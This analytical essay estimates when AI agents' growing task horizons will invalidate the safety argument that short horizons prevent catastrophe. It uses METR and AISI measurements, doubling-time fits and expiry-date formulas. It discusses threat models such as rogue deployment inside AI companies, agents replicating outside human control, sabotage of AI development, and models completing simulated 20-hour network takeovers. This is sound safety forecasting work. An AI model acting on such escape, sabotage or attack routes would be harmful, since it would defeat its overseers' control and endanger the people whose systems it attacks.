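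Jurkovic looked for past breakthroughs of that size. He estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, delivered 9 to 15 months of ordinary progress, though he suspected this was too low. A jump that large would therefore take about five such inventions in quick succession. He thought AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, had delivered at least five years of progress at once, but only in its own field. A similar leap in programming might automate AI research and lead to further breakthroughs. He thought this was the most likely route to a one-year horizon within six months, and put the overall chance of reaching one at under 2%, or around 3% after allowing for things he hadn't thought of.

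The weak point in the argument is the assumption that a task requiring a year of labour also requires a one-year horizon. One critic replied to Jurkovic that AI can already do work that would take a person more than a year, such as writing a billion words of fiction, because the work divides into short pieces. The horizon needed depends on the longest piece that can't be divided, and it isn't obvious that any catastrophe contains one that takes a year. The critic thought that agents able to do month-long tasks reliably might be no more limited by task length than people are. He considered it unlikely but possible that week-long tasks would be enough.

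This criticism of the argument seems right, although a year could still be a reasonable figure. If the catastrophe took fifty years of labour in total, as Jurkovic's own view allows, the required horizon would be a year if the longest indivisible part were only a fiftieth of the whole. Nobody has worked out that fraction. Reducing the required horizon from a year to a month removes about three and a half doublings from the safety margin, and reducing it to a week removes more than five and a half. If it were a week, agents with a horizon of a working week would have roughly no margin left, except that the critic meant reliable success, not success half the time.

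Jurkovic's definition of a catastrophe also raises the threshold. A catastrophe that kills thousands of people could take far less work than one that kills 100 million, so his 2,000-hour figure doesn't apply to catastrophes in general.

### How one forecaster's threshold moved

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use a closely related threshold. They forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is close to the automation of engineering that METR thinks a tenfold research speed-up would require, though it isn't itself a catastrophe.

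The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one year. He uses the 80% horizon, which requires success on four in five projects of that length. The reason given is "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a new model. He had not measured how long a task an automated coder must handle.

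Someone who sees week-long tasks done well can reasonably conclude that year-long ones require less extra skill than they had supposed. The required horizon can therefore fall while the measured one rises, which shrinks the margin from both sides. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo was then using. A safety case based on a three-year threshold would have lost that much time without any agent becoming more capable.

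Kokotajlo's one year and METR's 20 hours answer different questions. METR named a level that it thought was still safe, while Kokotajlo estimated the level at which the change happens. They could both be right, in which case the threshold for automating research is far above 20 hours. Kokotajlo's figure is also more demanding because it requires an 80% success rate. METR expected 80% horizons to be about a quarter of 50% horizons, so an agent with a one-year horizon at 80% might have a 50% horizon of around four years. The project has since published another update, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Quickly, There's No Time* as part of a general move towards shorter timelines after METR's findings at Anthropic.

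### Harms that take hours or days

All the thresholds so far are for large projects carried out by AI. The most direct objection to premise 1 is that some serious harms take only hours or days of skilled work, or that a person could do the long part and leave only short tasks to the AI.

Biological risk is an example of the second kind. In the same system card that reports GPT-5's time horizon of just over two hours, OpenAI said it was treating the model as having a "High" capability in biology and chemistry and had activated the corresponding safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it thought the model was close to being able to. OpenAI is mainly worried here about the knowledge a model can pass on to a person who then carries out the project, so a short time horizon would be no safeguard.

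The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyberattack ability directly, using simulated computer networks called cyber ranges where it can watch a model attempt a complete attack. An attack on one range, which imitates a corporate network, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. That is longer than almost all the tasks in METR's earlier sets, and the attack resembles a feared act much more closely than ordinary programming does.

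According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second range focused on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

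AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a month later a newer version of the same model completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for precise rates. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%, so the results on the first range alone don't prove that the newer version is better. Its success on the second range, which no model had completed before, makes an improvement more likely. Either way, two companies' models can sometimes carry out a 20-hour attack from start to finish.

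These results may also understate what the models could do. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, and AISI expected a higher limit to improve its results further.

The usual reply, which AISI also makes, is that a simulated range is much easier to attack than a real target. The simulated networks are small and weakly protected, the model starts with access to them, no defender responds during the attack, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. This reply is strong for hospitals or power companies with competent security teams, but weak for organisations whose networks resemble the range.

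Another reply is that one intrusion is not a catastrophe. Taking over one small company's network can ruin that company, but it normally doesn't kill thousands of people or cost billions. To do that, an attacker would have to reach an exceptionally important target, which is likely to be better defended, or attack a great many ordinary ones. The second possibility is a problem for premise 1, because a thousand separate intrusions of 20 hours each add up to 20,000 hours of human work, yet none requires a horizon of more than 20 hours. Jurkovic's critic similarly named coordinated attacks on critical infrastructure as a catastrophe that might contain no especially long task. He thought such attacks were very unlikely in the near term. The main obstacles he saw were programming skill, access to unmonitored computing power and the ability to follow a plan without blundering, of which only the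 last has much to do with task length.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's task set, a difference of more than four doublings. Parts of an attack are also easy to check, since an attempt to enter a system either works or fails. If the whole attack were this easy to check, a threshold of 20 hours would correspond to one hour on METR's scale.

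AISI's results suggest that the advantage is smaller for complete attacks. If it were twentyfold, the early Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon would become 320 hours, and a model with that horizon should nearly always succeed at a 20-hour attack. Even the newer version failed in 4 of 10 attempts. On self-contained hacking exercises, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more every time. The longest of these took 12 hours, so length explains part of the difference, but connecting many steps across a network also seems to be harder for agents than solving one contained problem of similar length. That supports the short-episode argument's premise that staying coherent over a long project is an obstacle in its own right. It also places the obstacle at around 20 hours for this kind of work, and agents now get past it about half the time.

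The figures below therefore can't be averaged into a single required horizon. METR's floor and Jurkovic's are more than six doublings apart, nearly twice the number between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Threat or milestone | Required horizon | Whose figure | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers work more than ten times faster | more than 20 hours (50% success) | METR | A level judged too low to be dangerous; no upper estimate |
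| Agents replicate outside human control | more than 20 hours (50% success) | METR | As above, and opponents matter more than length |
| Small rogue deployment inside an AI company | perhaps 12 to 16 hours or less | Inferred from METR's finding | Weak; METR gives no hours |
| Sabotage of AI development | none given | METR left it out in November 2025 | Task length is a poor measure |
| Automated coder | 1 year (80% success), previously 3 years | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Personal median, revised after one impressive model |
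| AI acting alone kills 100 million people | at least 2,000 hours | Jurkovic | Rough floor for total labour, used as a horizon |
| The same event | about a month, possibly a week | A critic of Jurkovic | Opinion; assumes reliable success |
| Takeover of a small, undefended network | about 20 hours | AISI | Models have done it in simulation; the human time is an estimate |
| Help for a novice seeking to cause biological harm | no meaningful horizon | Inferred from OpenAI's precautions | The person carries out the long project |

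## Calculating the expiry date

The safety margin is a number of doublings, so multiplying it by the time each doubling takes gives the time until it runs out. If agents are three doublings short of a dangerous horizon and their horizon doubles every four months, they will reach it in twelve months. Most real gaps aren't a whole number of doublings, but the exact number can be calculated as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the dangerous horizon to the current one.

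### The formula

Suppose the best agents have a horizon of H₀ hours on some starting date, and the horizon doubles every D months. After m months it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

because m/D is the number of doublings that fit into m months. The argument expires when H reaches the required horizon, R. At that point 2^(m/D) = R/H₀, and taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives m/D = log₂(R/H₀). Multiplying by D gives the number of months, so

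expiry date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times one has to double 1 to reach it. For example, log₂(8) is 3, because doubling 1 three times gives 2, 4 and 8. On a calculator without a log₂ key, one divides the logarithm of the number by the logarithm of 2.

The present horizon is that of the best model measured so far, and the starting date is that model's release date, not the date METR published the measurement. Kinniment and colleagues published their update 11 weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so counting from publication would put every expiry date 11 weeks too late. The required horizon has to be in human time and at the same success rate as the present one. If the present horizon is already longer than the required one, the logarithm is negative and the expiry date is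 in the past.

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, which is a strong assumption for a projection over several years.

### A worked example

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and its measured horizon is about 12 hours. If the required horizon is one work month, or 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour work year), the measured horizon must grow by a factor of 167 ÷ 12 = 13.9. That is log₂(13.9) = 3.8 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would reach 167 hours 3.8 × 4 = 15.2 months after the release, in May 2027.

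The table repeats this calculation for a work week and a work year. Together with the month, these cover the range of thresholds in the dispute over Jurkovic's estimate. The table uses three doubling times: about seven months for 2019 to 2025 on METR's original task set (METR, 2026), four months for METR's earlier chart (Newsroom America), and 3.6 months from the press account of the November update.

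| Required horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | Doubling time 7 months | Doubling time 4 months | Doubling time 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work week (40 hours) | 1.7 | February 2027 | September 2026 | August 2026 |
| Work month (167 hours) | 3.8 | April 2028 | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | May 2030 | July 2028 | April 2028 |

At either of the faster rates, agents' task horizons passed one work week before the autumn of 2026. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could take as little as a week of coherent work can therefore no longer rely on the short-episode argument, unless they expect the slow trend to return. Even then, the argument would last only until February 2027. A work year is 50 times as long as a work week, but at a doubling time of four months, agents would reach it less than two years after the work week.

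### Starting from a newer model

The calculation can also start from GPT-6 Astra, the newest model with a usable time horizon, although that horizon is only a rounded press figure of about a working week. Naam reports a roughly matching estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's internal index of AI capability to infer that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

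A 40-hour time horizon has to double 2.1 times to reach a work month. Starting from September 2026, that would happen in November 2027 if the horizon doubles every seven months, in May 2027 if every four, and in April 2027 if every 3.6. The first date is five months earlier than in the table, the second is unchanged, and the third is a few weeks later.

Going from 12 to 40 hours in seven months is one doubling every four months. A forecaster who had assumed that doubling time could keep the same expiry date, but one who had assumed seven months would have to move the date five months earlier. This is only a rough check, because METR measured the two models on different task sets. If Astra's true horizon were 30 hours, the bottom of Todd's range, the middle date would be about seven weeks later.

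### How errors move the date

The formula depends on the horizons only through their ratio, so the expiry date comes one doubling time earlier if the present horizon is really twice the measured value, or if the required horizon is half of what people believed. An error of a factor of ten in either horizon moves the date by log₂(10), or about 3.3, doubling times. That is about 13 months at the four-month rate and 23 months at the seven-month rate.

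These rules convert the measurement problems into calendar time. If the doubling time is four months, the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered in METR's human times, a factor of 2.3, moves the date by just under five months in either direction. Counting failed human attempts brings it forward by roughly six to ten weeks. These errors are unlikely to cancel out, because they would have to stretch both horizons equally, and the required horizons don't come from METR's timings.

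The largest uncertainty of this kind is in the required horizon, for which published estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred. But a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, as Naam points out about gaps between benchmarks and real work. At the four-month doubling rate, the disagreement changes the expiry date by a little more than two years.

An error in the doubling time, by contrast, recurs with every doubling. If each doubling takes a month longer than expected, the date is delayed by one month for every doubling left. Counting from Opus 4.6, that delay is 1.7 months for the work week and 7.4 months for the work year.

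Whether the starting level or the growth rate matters more therefore depends on how distant the threshold is. Opus 4.6's 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, the dates calculated from its two ends are about 15 months apart, whatever the threshold. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to seven months delays the date by 6 months for a work week, 13 for a work month and 25 for a work year. So the starting level is the main uncertainty for the week, the two are about equally important for the month, and the growth rate matters most for the year. Their effects are equal at a little over four doublings, or a task of around 230 hours.

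The most useful further research depends on the threshold. A developer worried about a week-long attack would learn more from longer tasks and better measurements of how long they take humans than from another study of the trend. For someone relying on a one-year threshold, it would be more useful to find out whether growth in task horizons is speeding up.

For the nearest thresholds, uncertainty about the starting level can leave it unclear whether the argument has already expired. The top of Opus 4.6's interval is well above 40 hours, which would mean that agents passed the work-week threshold before the model came out. If the true level is instead at the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, then 40 hours is 2.9 doublings away, and agents would not reach it until late January 2027 at the four-month rate.

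### Published crossing dates

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) makes the same kind of projection to estimate when companies might build their own software with agents instead of buying it. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of the best models' horizons in METR's TH1.1 data, plotted by release date, and extends the line until it crosses a work week, month or year. For models released since 2023, the fitted doubling time is 129 days (4.2 months), with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days.

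On that trend, agents reach a 50% success rate on work-week tasks around December 2026 and on work-month tasks around September 2027. A slower trend, fitted to models since 2019, gives November 2027 and November 2028.

With Opus 4.6 as the starting point and a doubling time of 4.2 months, the formula gives June 2027 as the date for a horizon of one work month. Malo and colleagues' date is three months later because they start from the fitted line instead of the latest record. Their two crossing dates imply that the line was at seven or eight hours in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours. Lee points out that Opus 4.6's measured horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier.

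One lucky measurement can't move a fitted line very far, but the line lags if growth is speeding up. GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached a task horizon of a working week in September, also about three months ahead of the line, so Opus 4.6's lead was probably not just luck. The change of task set makes this weaker evidence than it looks.

To put a range around their dates, Malo and colleagues resample the models 10,000 times. Each time, they draw a new list at random from the original one, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. They then refit the line and note when it crosses the threshold. The middle 90% of the results for the work month run from April 2027 to February 2028.

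This range shows how much the date depends on which models happen to be in the data. It leaves out several other sources of error:

- The resampling doesn't vary METR's tasks, as Malo and colleagues acknowledge. It also takes the human times as given. An error in those times by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would move the date by five months in either direction, which alone is as wide as the published range.
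- The data end with models released in April 2026. Malo and colleagues also follow METR in excluding any model with a horizon above 16 hours, which removes the strongest one, measured at 17.4. The line stood at only ten or eleven hours that month. METR has good reason to distrust such values, but a rule that excludes only high ones tends to pull the line down and the dates back.
- Each resampled line is straight, so the range doesn't allow for a change in the trend after the data end.

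A test in the same study suggests how serious the last omission could be. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to only the best models of 2023 and 2024 and compared it with the eight that followed. All eight were above the line, and the median model had 3.6 times the predicted horizon, a difference of 1.8 doublings. If the current line is wrong by as much in the same direction, agents would reach the work month around the start of 2027, before the early end of the published range. The test doesn't make another such error likely, since eight successive models from one period of fast progress aren't eight independent tests. But it does mean that a 90% range from resampling shouldn't be read as having a 90% chance of containing the true date.

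### Planning for the early end of the range

Suppose a company's safety case depends on agents being unable to do work-month tasks, and it needs six months to build the safeguards that will replace that argument. If it plans around Malo and colleagues' central date of September 2027, it will start in March 2027. If it plans around the early end of their range, April 2027, it should have started in October 2026, the month they published the projection.

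If the company waits until March to start on its safeguards and agents reach the threshold in April, it will operate for five months without a valid safety argument. If it instead starts in October and the argument lasts until September, it will have its safeguards five months before it needs them. Having them early costs money and may slow down its staff, but it doesn't expose anyone to a catastrophe. By planning for the median, the company accepts roughly even odds that its safeguards will come too late.

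How early is early enough depends on how much worse it is to be late. Say each month of unnecessary safeguards costs an amount a, while each month without protection costs b. Let F be the probability that the argument has already expired by the planned date. Postponing the safeguards by another month saves a if the argument still holds and costs b if it doesn't, so the expected saving is a × (1 − F) and the expected loss is b × F. Postponement stops being worthwhile when these are equal, at

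F = a ÷ (a + b)

The median, where F is one half, is the right choice only if being late is no worse than being early. If being a month late, and so unprotected, is 19 times as bad as being a month early, F is 1 in 20, and the company should plan for the 5th percentile. Nobody can say exactly how bad a month of exposure to a catastrophe is, but it is hard to defend any estimate that would bring F close to one half.

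Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 shows how a careful median can mislead. Early that year, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, her median was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40. A month later Opus 4.6 was at around 12 hours, and she concluded that she had guessed too low. If the press figure is right, GPT-6 Astra reached her 80th percentile with almost four months of the year left. One forecast is weak evidence, but a company that had planned for 40 hours would have been better prepared than one that had planned for 24.

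The expiry date is earlier still for risks inside AI companies, because METR's tracker covers only public models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased in early November. If a company's internal models are four months ahead of its public ones, the argument expires four months sooner for anything the internal models could do before release.

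When errors in the inputs are independent, their combined effect on the early end of the range is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared shifts they cause. This is a better approximation than choosing the most pessimistic value for every input. For example, with Opus 4.6 at 66 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would have reached the work month by the end of June 2026, but both values are unlikely and the combination is less likely than either.

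For instance, someone might think that a catastrophe takes a work month but that this could be wrong by a factor of four. At the four-month rate, an error that large shifts the date by eight months, and the possible error in METR's human times shifts it by just under five. Combined, the two come to a little over nine months, less than their sum of nearly thirteen. Subtracting nine months from the central date of May 2027 gives August 2026, so a developer with this much doubt about the threshold should already have a replacement for the argument.

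## How fast the horizon doubles, and whether it will go on

Published doubling times for METR's time horizon range from about three months to about seven. For a threshold of one work year, using the longest instead of the shortest moves the expiry date more than two years later. Like Malo and colleagues' dates, all of these figures come from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of record-setting models' horizons. The doubling time in days is 1 divided by the line's slope, in doublings per day. Fitting a straight line assumes that the doubling time is constant and doesn't test whether it is.

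### The estimates and why they differ

| Source | Task set | Models included | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | original | 2019 to early 2025 | about 207 days | – |
| METR | TH1 (original) | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 |
| METR | TH1.1, with TH1 values before 2023 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | – |
| METR | TH1 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 |
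| METR | TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| METR | TH1 | since 2024 | 109 days | – |
| METR | TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | – |
| Malo and colleagues | TH1.1 | since 2023 | 129 days | 102 to 154 |
| Kinniment and colleagues | TH1.1 and TH2 together | up to autumn 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | – |

The estimated doubling time depends most on the starting year. On TH1.1, it is 196 days for the full series, 131 for models since 2023 and 89 for models since 2024. This pattern would be expected if the horizon grew slowly until about 2023 and faster afterwards, because a line fitted to the whole period averages the two rates. The upper end of the interval for models since 2023 is 161 days, well below 196. Using a seven-month doubling time to estimate when a safety argument will expire therefore assumes that growth will slow down.

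Short windows contain few models, so a few new releases can change the estimated doubling time. In August 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, after a few new releases, METR's fit to all models since 2024 on the same task set gave 109 days, shorter than either of Greenblatt's yearly figures.

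The newest models affect the fitted trend most and are also measured least precisely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of 3.2 months between the two models. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 1.9 to 4.7 months. In April 2026 Lee concluded from this interval that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

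Changes in the task set also affect the measured doubling time. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, its estimates for old models fell and its estimates for new ones rose. On TH1, the horizon went from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 two years later, or one doubling every 4.8 months. On TH1.1, the same two models are at 3.6 and 320 minutes, or one doubling every 3.8 months. The difference came mainly from the changed tasks and chance variation between runs, and to a small extent from METR's new testing software. The doubling time for the full series stayed at 196 days, partly because METR did not retest any model from before 2023 and reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

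METR also retested only 14 of its 33 models. Of the others, some had been withdrawn by their companies, some needed a different scaffold, and some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend much. Eleven of the 14 had set records, compared with 17 of the original 33.

These differences make it hard to say whether the November figure shows a speed-up. The doubling time of about 110 days is shorter than the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023 but longer than the one for models since 2024, and it is based partly on tasks that the earlier fits lacked. The safest reading is that horizons have kept doubling at roughly the pace of the last two or three years.

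Errors in the human times matter less for the doubling time than for the level of the horizon. ErnestScribbler found shifts of less than 10%, which would change a doubling time of four months by under two weeks. Over the 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6 to a work month, the difference would be at most about a month and a half. The possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people is untested and could matter more. If, for this reason, a task listed as twice as long as another would really take people of equal skill 2.2 times as long, each listed doubling would be 1.14 real ones. A doubling time of four months would then really be three and a half months.

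Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AIs. The best models' horizons passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the fast growth since 2023 may have required little improvement in ability. But this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because growth didn't slow once horizons passed half an hour. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, at 320, the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months.

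### Different kinds of work

All of these estimates are for software tasks with automatic scoring. METR also compared nine benchmarks from different fields and found a median doubling time of about four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months. 3.8 doublings would take less than ten months at the fastest rate and more than five years at the slowest. The safety argument's expiry date therefore depends heavily on which kind of work the catastrophe would require.

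A piece in Transformer, an AI newsletter, objects that the other benchmarks share the faults of METR's own. It says that annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. This is a good reason not to count the nine benchmarks as nine independent confirmations of a four-month trend. Shared faults are a weaker explanation for the spread in the results, because they would tend to make the results more alike.

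AISI first estimated that the time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. It later shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and new models then exceeded that trend too. A developer who had used the first estimate to predict when a cyber safety case would expire would have had less than 60% of the time it expected, even if the newest models had stayed on the revised trend.

A computer can check the answers to programming, mathematics and hacking exercises. Developers can therefore train models on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This method is much harder to use on tasks that can't be scored automatically, so progress on those may be slower. Success rates on real research tasks at OpenAI have also risen quickly, though from a much lower level than benchmarks would suggest.

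### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures to test the hypothesis that the doubling time is constant. The measures were METR's TH1.1 horizons; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and WeirdML, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

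Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest is a single straight line. Another has one line for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. Most of the rest bend upwards, and the most extreme is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI compared how well the curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated this. It also checked whether the ranking of the curves changed when it left out single data points, or when it counted only record-setting models rather than every major release.

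On three of the four measures, including METR's horizons, the single straight line predicted worse than curves that allow for acceleration. The pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, did best overall. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, the single line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies have not aimed their recent training at a setting with so few attempts and no tools. But it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, which is too little to detect most changes in the rate of improvement.

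The date when short task horizons stop being a safety argument depends heavily on which kind of acceleration this was. If the trend is two straight lines, the pace changed once, around the end of 2024, and has been steady since, so a forecast can use the recent doubling time and ignore the older one. If the trend bends upward, doubling times are still shrinking and the recent one is already out of date. Epoch AI could not rule out an upward bend, because several bending curves predicted about as well as the two lines on individual measures.

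*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* comes to much the same conclusion about the TH1.1 data alone. Four growth models fit those data about equally well, as measured by the accuracy of their predicted probabilities and by how well they predict each observation from the others, but their forecasts differ widely. More curve-fitting is unlikely to settle soon which model is right, so the choice has to rest on what is causing the growth.

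A single release can look like a break in the trend. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the model's jump in ECI into 2.86 horizon doublings in the two months since Opus 4.6, which would have taken the horizon from 12 hours to 87. METR later measured about 16 hours or more, but that was at the ceiling of its task set, so the measurement cannot rule out the estimate. Five months after the announcement, however, GPT-6 Astra, tested on longer tasks, had a horizon of about 40 hours, so the 87-hour estimate was probably at least twice the true horizon.

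The weak step was converting ECI points into a time horizon. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, but this describes the average over past models. An unusual new model may do especially well on whatever the index contains and less well on long tasks. A real jump in the horizon is still possible, and none of the smooth curves would predict it, which is another reason to have plans ready before the central date.

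### AI that speeds up its own development

The AI Futures Project forecasts with a growth curve in which each doubling can take less time than the last. Part of the case for such a curve is that people have no clear maximum task length, since somebody who can run a six-month project can usually run a twelve-month one without learning much more. For AI to match people at every length, its horizon would at some point have to grow faster than a constant doubling time allows.

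*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines an agent's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one, rather than the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

Much of this gap comes from the difference in how steeply agents' and people's success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that with each doubling of task length, an agent's log-odds of success fall by 0.7 and people's by 0.5. An improvement that raises the agent's log-odds by 0.1 at every length moves its 50% horizon by 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or 0.14 doublings. It moves the crossing point by 0.1 ÷ (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.5 doublings, three and a half times as far. If agents' success comes to fall no faster than people's, the crossing point moves to infinity.

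The reasoning is sound, but 1.9 months is a poor basis for estimating dates. METR's contractors had little incentive to finish long tasks, so their success rate probably fell faster with task length than it would for people who had to finish. If the true human figure in the example is 0.3, the crossing point moves less than twice as fast as the 50% horizon.

The other reason to expect shorter doublings is that AI now does part of the work of developing AI, so better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on 11 weeks with the company's internal data. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys, and it held about 15 interviews.

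METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. On this measure, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges the overall factor to be about two, with a range of 1.3 to 3, relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025.

The cause of the speed-up was harder to find. METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, which rules out the simplest explanation. Rodriguez adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and everything else for about 0.2.

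Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI still helps mainly as an assistant and is only beginning to make fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because staff had given them little thought and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

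Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but outsiders still have to take METR's word for the 80%. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

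The published scores are also consistent with slower progress. Rodriguez relays the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for the jump, he gets a speed-up of about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. That is a fair defence of METR, but it won't persuade readers who want to see the unpublished reasons.

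When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was smaller, at 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic may simply have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks. METR also concedes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison, and that AECI covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the improvement.

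Anthropic's statements have moved towards METR's estimate. In August it reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in its share-sale filing that it has crossed the threshold. Both METR and Anthropic therefore support a figure of about two, but their estimates rest on the same private data.

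It is uncertain how much of this carries over to task horizons. If horizon doublings sped up as much as AECI, the doubling time would shrink from 131 days to 69, or 2.3 months. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, agents would then reach a work month in late January 2027. METR's range for the speedup, a factor of 1.3 to 3, gives dates from early December 2026 to the end of March 2027.

The 3.6-month fit shows no such halving. One likely reason is that Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models, while the study at Anthropic included three stronger models that the company had not released. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace was unchanged apart from a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal models make this hard to defend. Adding the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published, to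 1.9. The faster rate is therefore the relevant one for dangers inside an AI company, while a doubling time of 3.6 to 4.3 months is better supported for public models. There is a risk that public releases will show the internal pace a few months later.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, which companies could expand quickly because it started from a small share of their computing power. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 5% of training compute and grows tenfold a year, while total compute grows fourfold. Its share rises to 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three. From then on, it can grow only as fast as the total. If this rapid expansion caused the short doubling times, they should lengthen again when it ends, perhaps to the earlier seven months.

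Funding also limits total compute. A company that multiplies its spending on chips, power stations and data centres every year will soon need more money than any investor can supply. Some forecasters expect this to slow progress around 2030, and expect the end of the reinforcement-learning boom to slow it as early as 2026 or 2027.

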